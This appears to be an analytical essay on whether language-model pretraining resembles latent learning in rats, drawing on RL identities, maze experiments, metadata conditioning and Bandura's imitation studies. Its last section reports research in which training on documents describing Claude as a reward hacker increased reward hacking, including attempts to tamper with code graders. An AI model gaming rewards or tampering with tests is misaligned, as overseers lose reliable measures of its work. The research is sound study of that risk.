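Training can reduce only the part of the loss that comes from the model's error, because the rest comes from randomness in the text. If a text records the rolls of a fair die, the best possible model gives each number a probability of one sixth, and its loss is 2.58 bits on every roll. Each roll still produces a gradient, which raises the probability of the number that came up and lowers the other five. Over many rolls these changes cancel out, so the model keeps getting corrections without learning anything about dice. Ordinary text is full of similarly unpredictable choices, including surnames, prices and arbitrary choices between synonyms.

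Learning to predict a token may have little value, even when the token is predictable. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative acknowledges this, giving the exact wording of a hasty online comment as an example. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an openly speculative blog post, argues that a reward carries few bits but all of them concern the task, whereas most of the bits in pretraining concern something else. As evidence, it claims that reinforcement learning improves models more than repeatedly training them to imitate their own successful answers, even though imitation supplies a correction at every token.

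An experiment by Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, fits this argument. They allowed training to change only 13 parameters of a model that scored 76% on school maths problems. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 91%, and supervised training on worked solutions raised it to 83%. They suggest that supervised training has to store irrelevant details of the solutions along with the useful ones, so it runs out of capacity. The size of the effect is uncertain, since a table in the same paper uses another team's figure of 88.2% for the model before this training. The model had also already learned to read and do arithmetic during pretraining, and nobody could have taught it those skills with so few bits. The blog post also says that reinforcement learning could not teach a model language from scratch.

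The information comparison is therefore good evidence that pretraining supplies far more correction than a typical reward does, but we can't infer much from it about how useful each bit is.

### Whether likelihood training is a form of reward

Dwarkesh Patel's description of imitation learning as reinforcement learning with one-token episodes has an exact mathematical version. Pretraining moves the model's parameters in the direction that increases log p(c), the log-probability of the correct token. Writing ∇ for the gradient with respect to the parameters, and using the fact that ∇p = p ∇log p, we get

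∇log p(c) = Σₐ p(a) × R(a) × ∇log p(a)

where R(a) is 1/p(a) if a is the correct token and 0 otherwise. All the terms for wrong tokens vanish, and in the remaining one p(c) cancels 1/p(c). But the sum also has the form of an average over tokens that the model samples, each with a reward R(a), which is exactly the form of a policy gradient.

In the teaspoon example, the reward for sampling "saucer" would be 1/0.15, or about 6.67. The model would receive it 15% of the time, and 0.15 × 6.67 = 1, so the average change is the same as in pretraining. This reward is odd because it is larger when the model gave the correct token a lower probability. Patel had described nearly the opposite, a reward that rises with how well the model predicted the token.

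*Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives this result for pretraining, and *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) derives the equivalent for supervised fine-tuning, the training on worked examples that follows pretraining. The argument applies to both because both use the same loss, as *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) explains.

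Another version of the identity leaves out the sampling. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) treats the fixed dataset as a record of actions and gives every token in it a score of 1. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) does the same, and notes that the actions come from a teacher rather than the learning model.

The identity has practical uses. Wu, Zhou and colleagues attributed instability in supervised fine-tuning to the 1/p factor, which becomes very large when the model assigns the correct token a very low probability. They cancelled the factor by multiplying each token's loss by that token's probability. For one small maths model, ordinary fine-tuning raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 15.9% to 18.0%, while the altered version raised it to 31.6%. Wu, Wang and colleagues instead changed the implied reward during pretraining. They found that concentrating more probability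 on the correct token improved the results of later reinforcement learning, although one might expect a model with more varied guesses to explore better.

The identity does not show that pretraining uses evaluative feedback. Calculating R(a) requires the correct token, and once the correct token is available, there is no need to sample a guess and score it. In the version where the score is always 1, the score carries no information, and everything the model learns comes from the choice of text.

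Sampling would also make learning far slower. The average change is the same, but pretraining makes that change every time. If the model gives a token a probability of 1 in 100,000, a sampling program would get no signal from almost every attempt, and then a reward of 100,000 when the model sampled that token.

The algebra is also too general, because it applies to anything that learns by maximizing the probability of correct answers, including a spam filter trained on labelled emails. If that counts as reward, hardly any machine learning is reward-free, and the word no longer refers to what Tolman and his opponents disagreed about, which was outcomes such as food. The reward in the identity also fails the test of independent identification in the passage that Meehl quotes, because mathematicians find it by working backwards from the learning rule. Wu, Zhou and colleagues rightly call the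 reinforcement-learning reading only a theoretical lens.

Researchers have also built versions of next-token prediction that do use reward. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), Dong, Dong and colleagues have a model reason in writing before it guesses the next token. The model makes eight attempts at each selected position and gets a reward of 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. The paper's opening illustration suggests that reinforcement learning could run throughout pretraining instead of coming only at the end. However, the researchers started from a 14-billion-parameter model that had already been pretrained and had learned to reason, and they skipped tokens that were easy to predict.

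*RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025) uses a finer reward. The model writes a short chain of thought, and the reward is how much this thought increases the log-probability of the actual next token. On a small model, the method raised the average score on maths and science benchmarks from 30.3% to 36.0%, while ordinary pretraining on the same text raised it to 30.9%. The reward is available at every position in a text, so evaluative feedback can be as dense as instructive feedback, although the experiments used only one random position per document.

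Both methods still use the correct token to calculate the reward. They are reinforcement learning because the text contains no correct chain of thought, so the model must try several and learn which ones help. Ordinary pretraining involves no such search.

### Prediction errors in animals

A defender of the comparison with Tolman's rats can accept all this and still argue that frequent correction is not unique to language models. Animals may also learn by predicting what they will sense next and correcting themselves when they are wrong. A rat in a maze sees, smells and touches something at every step, so it could receive corrections at least as often as a model does.

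Dolan and Dayan distinguish two kinds of prediction error that could drive an animal's learning. A reward prediction error is the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got. A state prediction error measures how surprising a new situation is, given what the animal expected to follow from its action. This second error doesn't require a reward, and an animal could use it to build the kind of knowledge that Tolman called a map.

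The arithmetic of a rat's learning can be almost the same as in pretraining. Suppose a rat expects a passage to lead to one of four places, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and it arrives at the third. A simple learning rule would move its estimate for that place towards 1 and the others towards 0, with corrections proportional to −0.5, −0.3, 0.85 and −0.05. These are the numbers from the teaspoon example with the signs reversed. The simulated maze agent of Menezes and colleagues learns in a similar way.

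Some of the evidence for such errors comes from people. Dolan and Dayan describe an experiment, modelled on Tolman and Honzik's, in which Gläscher and colleagues first taught participants thoroughly which states their choices led to, then told them what those states were worth. The participants' first choices afterwards drew on what they had learned. Brain scans showed activity matching state prediction errors in parts of the parietal and prefrontal cortex, and activity matching reward prediction errors in the ventral striatum. These scans show a correlation, so they cannot establish that the errors caused the learning. Unlike rats, the participants also learned about the rewards through words.

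Dolan and Dayan think the chemical messenger dopamine probably plays a role in both kinds of learning, so it may not offer a way to separate them, even though much evidence links brief bursts of dopamine to reward prediction errors. They cite rats that had learned to avoid an unpleasantly salty stimulus. When the rats met it again while short of salt, they were attracted to it immediately, and activity rose sharply in the brain regions that produce dopamine. This suggests that dopamine is involved when an animal uses a stored prediction in a new way, but it does not show that dopamine carries the error that created the prediction.

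Simulated agents can learn from sensory information alone. *Breaching the Bottleneck* (Arnold, Suzuki and colleagues, 2024) calls dependence on a single measure of success a "reward bottleneck", and cites Tolman and Honzik's rats as animals that avoid it. In its simulations, agents had to reach a target they saw in randomly rotated coordinates, so each agent had to discover how its movements changed what it saw. A standard reinforcement-learning agent needed more than 3,000 trials to perform well. Agents that evolved over many generations learned about 300 times faster, and eventually did so without using reward. However, reward had guided learning in earlier generations, so it helped create the ability to learn without it.

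None of this proves that Tolman's rats learned from sensory prediction errors, but it makes the idea plausible. So the contrast with language models has to depend on what the corrections change, not just on how frequent they are.

### Falling loss and flat error curves

Pretraining corrects the same probabilities the model later uses to generate text, so each useful correction improves its measured performance. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has a loss of about 15.6 bits per token, and the loss starts falling almost as soon as training begins. By contrast, Blodgett's late-fed rats did not make fewer errors until they found food. The rats' learning therefore seems to count as latent, unlike the model's.

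This argument has a weakness: the loss measures what pretraining trains the model to do, whereas the maze curve counts wrong turns that the rats had little reason to avoid. If the rats were learning where the alleys led, their expectations must have been improving too, and a graph of their surprise at each junction might have fallen from the first day. A fair comparison would set that graph beside the loss, or compare the count of blind alleys with something pretraining does not train for directly, such as how often a base model gives a helpful answer.

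The objection narrows the argument but does not defeat it. A rat's expectation about an alley is separate from its behaviour, and affects where the rat goes only if the rat wants something. A language model outputs its prediction directly, so it needs no further motive to display what it has learned about the next token. Pretraining is therefore not latent learning with respect to prediction itself. The contrast with rats is partly one of degree, since the unfed rats in Tolman and Honzik's experiment improved somewhat, but no maze experiment scored the rats directly on what they expected.

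Much of what a model learns can be hard to see in the average loss, even as that average falls. Suppose a model learns a fact that matters for one token in every million and saves it 10 bits each time. The average loss falls by only 0.00001 bits per token, too little to notice on a graph. The learning is visible in the model's output, but only to someone who checks one of those tokens.

Pretraining could also be latent for tasks other than prediction, where a model may have relevant knowledge that it does not use. Dong and colleagues report an example, although their starting model had already been through post-training. On the easiest of their three sets of tokens, the model's most probable token was correct 41.6% of the time. When the same model had to reason in writing before guessing, it was correct only 3.3% of the time. After 1,000 steps of training with reward, it reached 45.1% while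 reasoning. The unfamiliar format may explain much of the initial failure, and the later success must partly reflect new learning about how to reason towards a token. But the model could evidently predict many of these tokens before the reward training, although it showed this ability only when it predicted them directly, as in pretraining.

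## Exploration, drive and withheld incentive in mazes and in pretraining

Even if a rat corrected its expectations as often as a language model does in pretraining, the two would get their experience in different ways. A rat explores and has drives, and in a latent-learning experiment the experimenter may withhold an incentive and supply it later. Pretraining has no obvious equivalent of exploration, drive or withheld incentive, although each has a possible substitute.

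| Feature | Rat in a maze | Model in pretraining | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Its turns determine what it meets next | Its predictions do not affect the next token | The model cannot seek out or avoid any part of the text |
| Drive | Experimenters can keep hunger or thirst low in training and raise it for the test | Developers build in no such state | Researchers need another condition to change before a test |
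| Withheld incentive | The rat wanted food before it ever entered the maze | The model would not work for anything that developers could hold back | Nothing corresponds to the rat's first meal in the maze |

### How exploration affects what rats learn

A rat that always turns left at a junction never finds out what is on the right, whereas a model's predictions in pretraining don't affect which text it sees. If the model gives the correct next token a very low probability, the training program changes its parameters more, but the text that follows stays the same.

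Rats also seem to learn more from some kinds of exploration than others. Menezes and colleagues describe an experiment with five groups of rats. Their text credits it to Karn and Munn, but their reference list gives Karn and Porter (1946), whose experiment Croake reviewed. One group explored a maze on five consecutive days, and each session ended when the rat reached the place where food would later be. Another group explored for equally long, but the experimenters removed these rats from wherever they happened to be. Two groups only got used to confinement, and the last had no preparation. Once there was food in the maze, the rats whose sessions had ended at the food site learned fastest, followed by the other group that had explored. This is weak evidence on its own, since Croake reports that the differences in Karn and Porter's experiment were not statistically significant.

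Sutherland and Linggard found a similar pattern in 1982 with a water maze, a pool in which rats must swim to a platform they cannot see. They repeatedly put some rats on the platform in its correct location and others on a platform in the wrong location. A third group spent the same phase in an unrelated pool in another room. When the rats later had to find the platform themselves, those that had been placed in the correct location found it quickly. Those placed in the wrong location were at first slower than the third group, but overtook it after learning the correct location. They had apparently still learned something useful about the surroundings.

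In both experiments, however, the experimenters decided where a session ended or where a rat sat. The results show that the content of a rat's experience matters, just as the content of a model's training text does, but not that a rat must choose its own experience to learn.

There is good evidence that rats can learn where a platform is without swimming to it. Gilroy and Pearce (2014), in *The Role of Local, Distal, and Global Information in Latent Spatial Learning*, placed rats on a platform just under the water in one corner of a square pool with black and white walls. Each rat stood there for 30 seconds, four times a session. The experimenters excluded any rat that fell off, so the rest had never swum in that pool before the test. When the experimenters later removed the platform and released the rats in the middle, the rats spent most of their time searching the correct corner. Horne,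 Gilroy and colleagues (2012), in *Latent spatial learning in an environment with a distinctive shape*, had used the same procedure in a rectangular pool and found similar results.

These rats were not completely passive, because they turned around on the platform and looked at the walls. Gilroy and Pearce found that the rats used the walls near the platform, and in one experiment the far walls, but found no evidence that they had learned a map of how the platform related to the pool as a whole. Even so, the rats had learned where to go without ever travelling there. Latent learning evidently does not require a rat to find its own way around, so the fact that pretraining text is fixed is not enough to rule out the comparison.

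### The successor representation

Menezes and colleagues used a simulation to ask why the course of exploration should matter. Their agent keeps its estimates of future visits in a table called a successor representation, where visits further in the future count for less. Leaving out the agent's choice of action, which the full version also records, the update after each step is

M(s, x) ← M(s, x) + α [1(s = x) + γM(s′, x) − M(s, x)]

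Here s is the place the agent has just left, s′ is the place it has reached, and x is any place in the maze. M(s, x) is the expected number of visits to x starting from s. The term 1(s = x) equals 1 if s and x are the same place and 0 otherwise. The discount γ sets how much less a later visit counts, and α sets the size of the correction. The expression in square brackets is the prediction error.

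Suppose a maze has three places in a row, called start, middle and end, and the agent walks straight through it on every run. All the estimates begin at zero, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. The estimates for the start change as follows:

| Runs completed | Visits to start | Visits to middle | Visits to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Many | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

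Information about the end works its way back by one place per run. To decide where to go, the agent multiplies the expected visits to each place by the reward there and adds up the results:

value of s = Σₓ M(s, x) × R(x)

While the maze is empty, every R(x) is zero, so every place has a value of zero and the agent has no reason to prefer one direction. If the experimenter puts a reward of 5 at the end, the agent needs to learn only that number. The start is then worth 0.81 × 5 = 4.05 and the middle 4.5, so the agent can head for the end without relearning the maze, as in the main result of latent learning.

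Even in the same maze, the table also depends on how the agent behaved. If it had turned back from the middle to the start half the time, its expected visits to the end, counted from the start, would settle at 0.68 instead of 0.81, and the same reward would give the start a value of only 3.40.

In the simulations, agents spent 50 trials in a maze without reward and then 50 trials with a reward at the goal. The unrewarded trials ended at the future goal for some agents, at the wrong place for others, and only when time ran out for a third group. All three groups later learned faster overall than agents that had not explored, and those that had finished at the goal learned fastest. Agents that had finished at the wrong place sometimes did worst in the first few rewarded trials, much like Sutherland and Linggard's rats.

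Some of the advantage may come from a modelling choice. Menezes and colleagues had the agent repeatedly replay a step from the goal to itself, except in the roaming condition, to imitate the time a rat spends shut in the goal box. In the three-place maze, this would raise the expected visits to the end from 1 towards 10 for an agent already there, and from 0.81 towards 8.1 for an agent at the start. They acknowledge that the choice is unconventional and that their agents learned poorly without it.

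Two other results complicate the idea that free exploration gives the rat an advantage over a model. Menezes and colleagues also tested Dyna-DQN, an agent that learns from stored experience but has no successor representation, and it did equally well however it had explored. The effect of exploration therefore depends on the learning rule. They also restricted the agents' choices during the unrewarded trials by adding one-way doors to the maze. Under a strict time limit, agents that had explored with doors later mastered the maze without them, while agents that had explored freely failed.

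An agent could learn the same table from a recording of somebody else's walk. It would then learn where that person tended to go, which is closer to what happens in pretraining.

### Borrowed exploration and machines that explore

The people who wrote the training text had explored. A cook may have burned the sauce several times before writing down the right temperature, and a model trained on the recipe benefits from those attempts. Patel made a similar point about people when he interviewed Richard Sutton in September 2025. Citing the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, he argued that nobody can work out from first principles how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare it safely, so each generation has to imitate its elders. Sutton agreed that this happens, but considered it a small addition to the trial-and-error and prediction learning that people share with other animals.

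Borrowed exploration substitutes for much of what a rat does in a maze, and it covers far more than any one learner could explore. But it was guided by what the explorer didn't know, not by what the model doesn't know. The cook experimented to resolve her own doubts about the sauce. A model that confuses two similar ingredients cannot look for a page that distinguishes them, and will meet one only if the developers happened to include it.

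Some training methods relax this limit. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) describes continued pretraining in which a model writes its own continuations of a text and training favours the ones that a judge model rates as better. The model's output then affects what it learns from. But the method started from a base model already trained on ordinary text. The judge's ratings are also evaluative feedback, which makes a model trained this way less like an unrewarded rat in another respect.

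Agents that explore without a task are a closer machine counterpart to the rats. In reward-free exploration, an agent first gathers experience and only later learns which outcomes are rewarded, as in the simulations by Menezes and colleagues. Curiosity-driven agents are rewarded for finding things they did not expect, so they seek out places where they predict poorly. This could be a reasonable model of an inquisitive rat, but it makes surprise a reward.

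The agent in *Unsupervised Predictive Memory in a Goal-Directed Agent* also resembles a rat. One part of it learned to predict what it would sense and stored the results in memory. Another part used that memory to choose actions and learned from reward. On its first visit to a T-shaped maze, the agent was collecting apples, and the objects in the two arms had no value. Agents that relied on reward to decide what to store did no better than chance when they later had one attempt to choose the correct arm.

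This experiment did involve reward. The apples were worth points, the predictive part also learned to predict reward, and the agent had practised the whole sequence many times with different objects. The agent is still a better counterpart to the rat than a language model is, because its predicting and acting were separate. It could store what was in each arm without this immediately affecting where it went, whereas a language model's next-token predictions are also its output.

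### Prompts and tags as substitutes for hunger

In the Iowa experiment, Spence and Lippitt kept their rats' hunger and thirst low during training, then made them either hungry or thirsty for the test. Developers could not do this in pretraining, because they do not build anything like hunger or thirst into a language model to make some outcomes worth more to it than others.

The best candidate for a substitute is the prompt, the text a model receives before it starts to write. A prompt can change a model's behaviour immediately without changing its parameters, just as hunger sent the Iowa rats to the left without teaching them anything new about the maze. Researchers have strengthened this resemblance by adding labels to the pretraining text and then using them to control the finished model.

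Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, trained a small model of 124 million parameters on tagged text. A separate program scored each sentence for offensiveness, and the researchers put a tag meaning "good" or "bad" before it based on the score. The model learned from both kinds of sentence, but it seldom produced offensive text when prompted with the "good" tag. Its output then had an average offensiveness score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model with ordinary pretraining.

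Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, used web addresses instead. For the first 90% of pretraining, each document came with the address of its source. For the rest, the addresses were absent, so that the model could also work without them. The researchers then asked the finished model, which had 1.6 billion parameters, common-sense questions without giving it any worked examples:

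| Address before the question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 54.7% |
| factmonster.com, a trivia site | 60.9% |
| boards.4chan.org, a forum known for offensive posts | 53.6% |

The model had the same parameters in all three rows. With 1,000 questions, each percentage has a sampling error of about 1.6 points, so the lower score with the forum's address may be due to chance, but the higher score with the trivia site's address probably isn't. The addresses had much less effect when each question came with worked examples, where suitable ones raised the average over ten tests from 56.7% to 57.2%.

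Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain what a tag does with a simple formula. If f stands for the kind of text, a model without tags predicts

p(token | text so far) = Σ_f p(token | text so far, f) × p(f | text so far)

Gao and colleagues point out that web pages about Tim Cook, the Apple executive, include both biographies and jokes about cooking. Suppose the text so far is equally likely to come from a biography or a joke, and the next word is "chief" with probability 0.30 in a biography and 0.02 in a joke. Without a tag, a model gives "chief" a probability of 0.16. A tag identifying the page as a biography removes the model's uncertainty about the kind of page and raises the probability to 0.30.

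On this account, a tag is closer to a sign on the maze wall than to hunger. It indicates what sort of text comes next but doesn't make any outcome more desirable. Korbak and colleagues' model would follow the "bad" tag as readily as the "good" one. Also, nothing a model writes could satisfy a tag the way eating satisfies a rat's hunger.

Castillo and colleagues built a model that comes closer to Tolman's experiments. It receives its labels through a channel that the text cannot alter, much as a rat's hunger is separate from what it sees in the maze. The channel can encourage or discourage any of 844 features of the writing, and in tests it steered the model more strongly than prompts steered comparable models. But the labels during training always described the passage that followed, so the model never learned about the text while the channel was inactive. When nobody sets the channel, the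 model fills it with its own forecast of the next passage.

*Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes scattering a warning tag through unsafe passages in the training text. When the trained model generates text, a search procedure steers it away from continuations where it is likely to produce the tag. This is a little like an animal avoiding a place where it expects something unpleasant, although the avoidance comes from the search procedure, not the model.

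Defenders of the comparison could object that tags can work without having been part of training. Gao and colleagues found that Wikipedia's address also reduced offensive output in a model after ordinary pretraining, though less than in the tagged model. Invented addresses such as factquizmaster.com also brought improvements, so the model was not just repeating what it had learned about one site. However, putting suitable addresses before test questions raised the ordinary model's average score only from 55.7% to 55.8%.

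Like hunger, a prompt can therefore change the learner's condition between training and testing so that stored knowledge shows in its behavior. It does this best when it contains little information about the task. A prompt with five worked answers is more like the food in Blodgett's maze, because it teaches the model something new while also changing what the model does. But a prompt cannot make the learner want something, as hunger does.

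### The incentive that nobody holds back

The rats that Blodgett began feeding only late in his experiment had wanted food long before they entered the maze. Food was an incentive he could withhold because they would have worked for it from the start, and a single meal changed how they ran.

Developers have nothing comparable to withhold from a model in pretraining. They introduce rewards later, in post-training, but these are numbers that a training program uses to adjust the model's parameters. If the program computed a reward and then left the parameters alone, the model would behave as before. Food, by contrast, already matters to a rat. It also passes the test in the passage that Meehl quotes, since it rewards rats in other situations. A base model has no prior interest in a high score that anyone could check in this way.

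Treating accurate prediction as the model's incentive would make the comparison worse. Training pushes the model towards accurate prediction from the first step to the last, so the incentive would never be withheld. Pretraining would then correspond to the control rats that found food on every run, whose learning showed in their performance from the start.

Developers reward helpfulness only after pretraining, so one could also say that they withhold this reward during pretraining. But "withheld" then means only that the reward comes later, not that the model already had a drive the reward would satisfy.

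### Sutton's argument that prediction is not a goal

Sutton would reject the idea that a model works for accurate prediction. He told Patel that having a goal is the essence of intelligence and that large language models don't have one. When Patel suggested next-token prediction, Sutton answered that it isn't a goal, because a model that predicts the tokens it receives doesn't affect them or anything else. He added that a system that only predicts accurately has no substantive goal.

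The argument assumes that a goal must concern something the learner can affect. If so, it succeeds, because a model's predictions during pretraining have no effect on the text. It also identifies a real difference between pretraining and the maze, where even a rat with no food to find can turn round to leave a blind alley, and so change what it sees next.

The assumption is questionable, though. A weather forecaster can have the goal of being right about tomorrow's rain without being able to influence it. Patel conceded only the weaker claim that next-token prediction is not a goal about the external world, and that seems accurate. But the forecaster also acts to improve her forecasts, for example by checking another instrument. A model in pretraining cannot do this because the training program makes all the improvements, so it is more natural to say that training has an objective than that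 the model has a goal.

Sutton also objected that language models are never surprised, because they do not change when something unexpected happens. Patel replied that next-token prediction involves exactly this kind of updating on surprise. Both are right about different stages. In pretraining, every unexpected token changes the parameters through the gradient. After release, the parameters normally stay fixed while people use the model. Patel pointed out that a model can still revise its approach within a single piece of reasoning, but this change is more temporary than the kind Sutton had in mind.

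Sutton also said that the next token is what the model should say, not what the world will do in response. This fits a chatbot better than a model in pretraining. During pretraining the model has no influence on the text, and the next token is an observation, like a new view for the rat. The same output becomes an action when someone uses the model to write.

His objection does not extend to all later training. When Patel brought up models that solve olympiad mathematics problems, Sutton accepted that they can have the goal of finding a proof, although he thought mathematics differs from learning about the physical world. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* also reports his view that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence, so he does not dismiss them in general. In his follow-up on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argued that imitation can help a model learn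 from what actually happens, even if it is not enough by itself.

That is a reasonable position about how to build capable systems, but it supports Sutton on the narrower question. If a model gets its goals from later training, it did not have them in pretraining, and developers had nothing to withhold. The goals present at that stage belonged to the people who wrote the text.

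## Learning from text that people wrote in pursuit of goals

People wrote most of the text in a pretraining corpus to achieve something, such as winning an argument, repairing a program or passing an exam, whereas the walls of a maze are not there to show the rat the way. Many of these writers then got a reward or a correction, such as a sale, a grade or an angry reply, and wrote differently the next time. A model that learns to predict their text learns facts, much as a rat may learn where an alley leads. It also learns what people do with facts, such as what a plumber recommends once a customer has described the leak.

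### Behavioural cloning

Behavioural cloning means training a learner to reproduce the actions in a record of somebody else's behaviour. To clone a driver, engineers record what she saw at each moment and how far she turned the wheel. They then train a program to give her action a high probability whenever it meets the same situation. If s is the situation, a is the recorded action and π is the program's probability for that action, training minimizes

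−Σ log π(a | s)

Next-token pretraining minimizes the same quantity, with the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action.

Suppose a beginner writes on a programming forum, "My loop skips items when I delete from the list. Why?" The answer that the beginner marks as solving the problem reads, "You are changing the list while looping over it. Loop over a copy." When the model reaches "Loop over a", the training program raises the probability of "copy". It makes a similar correction at every earlier token, so the model also becomes slightly more likely to start a reply with a diagnosis and follow it with a remedy. After many such threads, the model has learned how to answer beginners as well as a fact about lists. It has also learned to write like the beginner, since the question is part of the same passage.

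The forum's readers affect what the model learns too. In this invented example, readers vote replies up or down, and the site hides the unpopular ones:

| Reply | Share of replies written | Chance of staying visible | Share of visible replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working fix | 50% | 80% | 85% |
| Wrong fix | 30% | 20% | 13% |
| Insult | 20% | 5% | 2% |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule:

p(reply | visible) = p(reply) × p(visible | reply) / p(visible)

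A model that reproduced the visible replies perfectly would give a working fix 85% of the time, although nobody had rewarded the model. The votes rewarded the people who wrote the replies and also determined which replies the model could copy. Real selection less reliably favors working fixes, because readers also vote for jokes and confident errors, and developers collect plenty of text that nobody has voted on.

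Cloning has well-known weaknesses. The person who answered the beginner may have run the code twice before replying, but the thread contains only the result. This fits the earlier experiment in which a model that imitated finished proofs did worse than an untrained one. Errors can also build up, because the model learns by continuing human text but has to continue its own text when it is used. If each step carries a 5% chance of a mistake that the recorded writers never had to recover from, the model completes 20 steps without such a mistake only 36% of the time.

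Even so, describing what the model acquires as a map without a response would be misleading, because its predictions are also its output. A model that has learned how people tend to answer a question tends to answer it the same way. In this respect, pretraining is closer to the theory of those of Tolman's opponents who explained learning solely by how often a stimulus and a response are paired.

### Bandura's experiment on imitation

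Observational learning, in which a learner acquires behaviour by watching somebody else, is a closer precedent for pretraining than maze learning. Neal Miller and John Dollard proposed in 1941 that it works only if the learner copies the behaviour and is rewarded for doing so. UTEP's teaching text *Albert Bandura* explains how the psychologist challenged their claim in 1965, and describes him as a student of Kenneth Spence, who had tested sated rats at Iowa.

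Bandura showed children a film in which an adult attacked a Bobo doll, a large inflatable clown. The film had three endings. In one, a second adult called the attacker "a strong champion" and gave him sweets and soft drinks, according to an open textbook from Texas Wesleyan University. In another, the second adult called him a bully and spanked him with a rolled-up magazine. The remaining children saw no consequences.

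The experimenters then left each child alone with the doll, without instructions. Children who had seen the adult punished imitated him less than the other two groups did. The experimenters then offered stickers and juice for each of the adult's actions that a child could reproduce. UTEP reports that the difference between the groups disappeared. According to a Macmillan chart caption, the children had learned more than they first showed.

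This is a learning–performance distinction for imitation, and a textbook chapter from Macmillan notes that Bandura explained his results much as Tolman had explained latent learning. The experiment supports the dissociation claim, because the children who saw the punishment could reproduce behaviour that they had mostly not displayed earlier. It also supports the acquisition claim, because nobody rewarded the children for learning, and those who saw no consequences learned as much as the rest. A follower of Miller and Dollard could reply that parents start rewarding children for imitation in infancy, so these children had reasons to pay attention before they saw the film.

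Bandura called the evidence only "suggestive" and favoured a contiguity theory, on which people learn to link things that occur together. He also reported that the effect of the film's ending came mainly from differences among the girls. In the second test, the children got both a reward and a clear request to show what they had seen, so some of them might have done so without the reward.

The result may not hold for other animals either. In Akins and Zentall's *Imitation in Japanese quail*, quail copied another bird's behaviour only if they had also seen that bird rewarded for it. The other quail may have learned nothing, or they may have learned the behaviour but had no reason to show it. A test like Bandura's second one could show which explanation is right.

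Pretraining resembles the film more than the maze in several ways. Someone else acts for their own reasons, the learner receives no reward, and the record often includes consequences, such as a grateful reply beneath an answer. But Bandura's children only had to watch, whereas a model has to predict each token and is then corrected. A closer experiment would stop the film every second, make the child guess the adult's next move, and then show it. The children also had to turn what they saw into their own movements, while a model reads and writes in the same tokens.

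### Base models in the role of an assistant

If pretraining teaches ways of acting, a suitable prompt should bring some of them out before any post-training. A plain instruction is often not enough, because a base model may continue the text instead of following it, as with the question about descaling a kettle.

Adding examples to the prompt makes a large difference. *In-Context Alignment* (2023) tested the base version of Meta's Llama-2 by putting an average of nine requests with good responses before each new request. With these examples, the base model did about as well as strong fine-tuned models. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) compared the next-token probabilities of base models with those of their fine-tuned versions and found that fine-tuning mainly taught the models the style of a responsible assistant.

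Examples in a prompt can also bring out behaviour they do not show. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) used a prompt that showed an assistant being helpful and honest. The prompt improved the models' scores on questions about avoiding harm, although it contained no example of the assistant resisting a harmful request. The models had apparently learned from ordinary text that a character who is considerate in one way is usually considerate in others.

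This ability depends heavily on how the prompt ends. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) compares 120 base models with their post-trained versions on tasks that call for a decision. When the prompt ended in a rigid format with a blank for the decision, the base models put about 90% of their probability on tokens that stated one. With a looser ending, the figure fell below 10%. Unlike a rat at a junction, which has to go somewhere, a base model can always continue with text in which nobody makes a decision.

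Bandura's second test is a reasonable comparison. The children showed more of what they had learned once the experimenters made clear what they wanted, and a base model behaves more like an assistant once the prompt makes clear what kind of text comes next. Nobody offers the model a reward for doing so. Like other worked examples in a prompt, the nine requests and responses may also teach the model a little.

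Recent base models are harder to interpret because the web now contains much text from chatbots. As *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) points out, nobody can rule out that newer base models such as Llama were trained on the output of other language models. If such a model answers politely, it may be imitating a chatbot whose developers used reward to make it polite. The 2021 experiment avoids most of this problem because it came before ChatGPT.

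### Changing the text to change the behaviour

Prompting shows that base models can act like assistants, but it doesn't show which training text they learned this from. To find out, researchers have added text about how AI systems behave to the training data, or removed it, and then measured the model's behaviour.

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. They generated two sets of documents about Anthropic's model Claude. One set described Claude as always hacking its rewards and the other as never doing so, but neither contained an example of the behaviour. They then continued training several pretrained models on one set or the other, going through the 149.9 million tokens about hacking or the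 92.3 million about not hacking three times.

The tests invited mild cheating. One asked for a persuasive review of a phone, and exaggerating its features counted as a hack. These are the rates for the two most capable models:

| Model | Before the documents | After documents about hacking | After documents about never hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

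The smaller models were less consistent. One did not hack more after training on documents about hacking, and another did not hack less after training on documents about never hacking. Some of the scoring criteria were vague enough that an honest answer could count as a hack. But the XL model also reasoned about maximizing reward in 7.3% of its responses, up from 0.5%, which is harder to explain as a flaw in the scoring.

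This result bears on the idea of a map because the documents contained only claims about Claude, which gave the models information but no behaviour to copy. A rat that learns where the water is should go there only if it is thirsty, but the models acted on what they had learned without any change in their incentives.

Realistic post-training removed most of the effect. Attempts to tamper with the tests that graded the model's code fell to about zero, and the remaining increases in reward hacking were slight. Another experiment suggests that some of the effect could still be hidden. Hu and colleagues used supervised training to make the models' reward-seeking reasoning rare, then rewarded the models for hacking in a simple exercise. Models trained on the documents about hacking returned to such reasoning much more often than the others.

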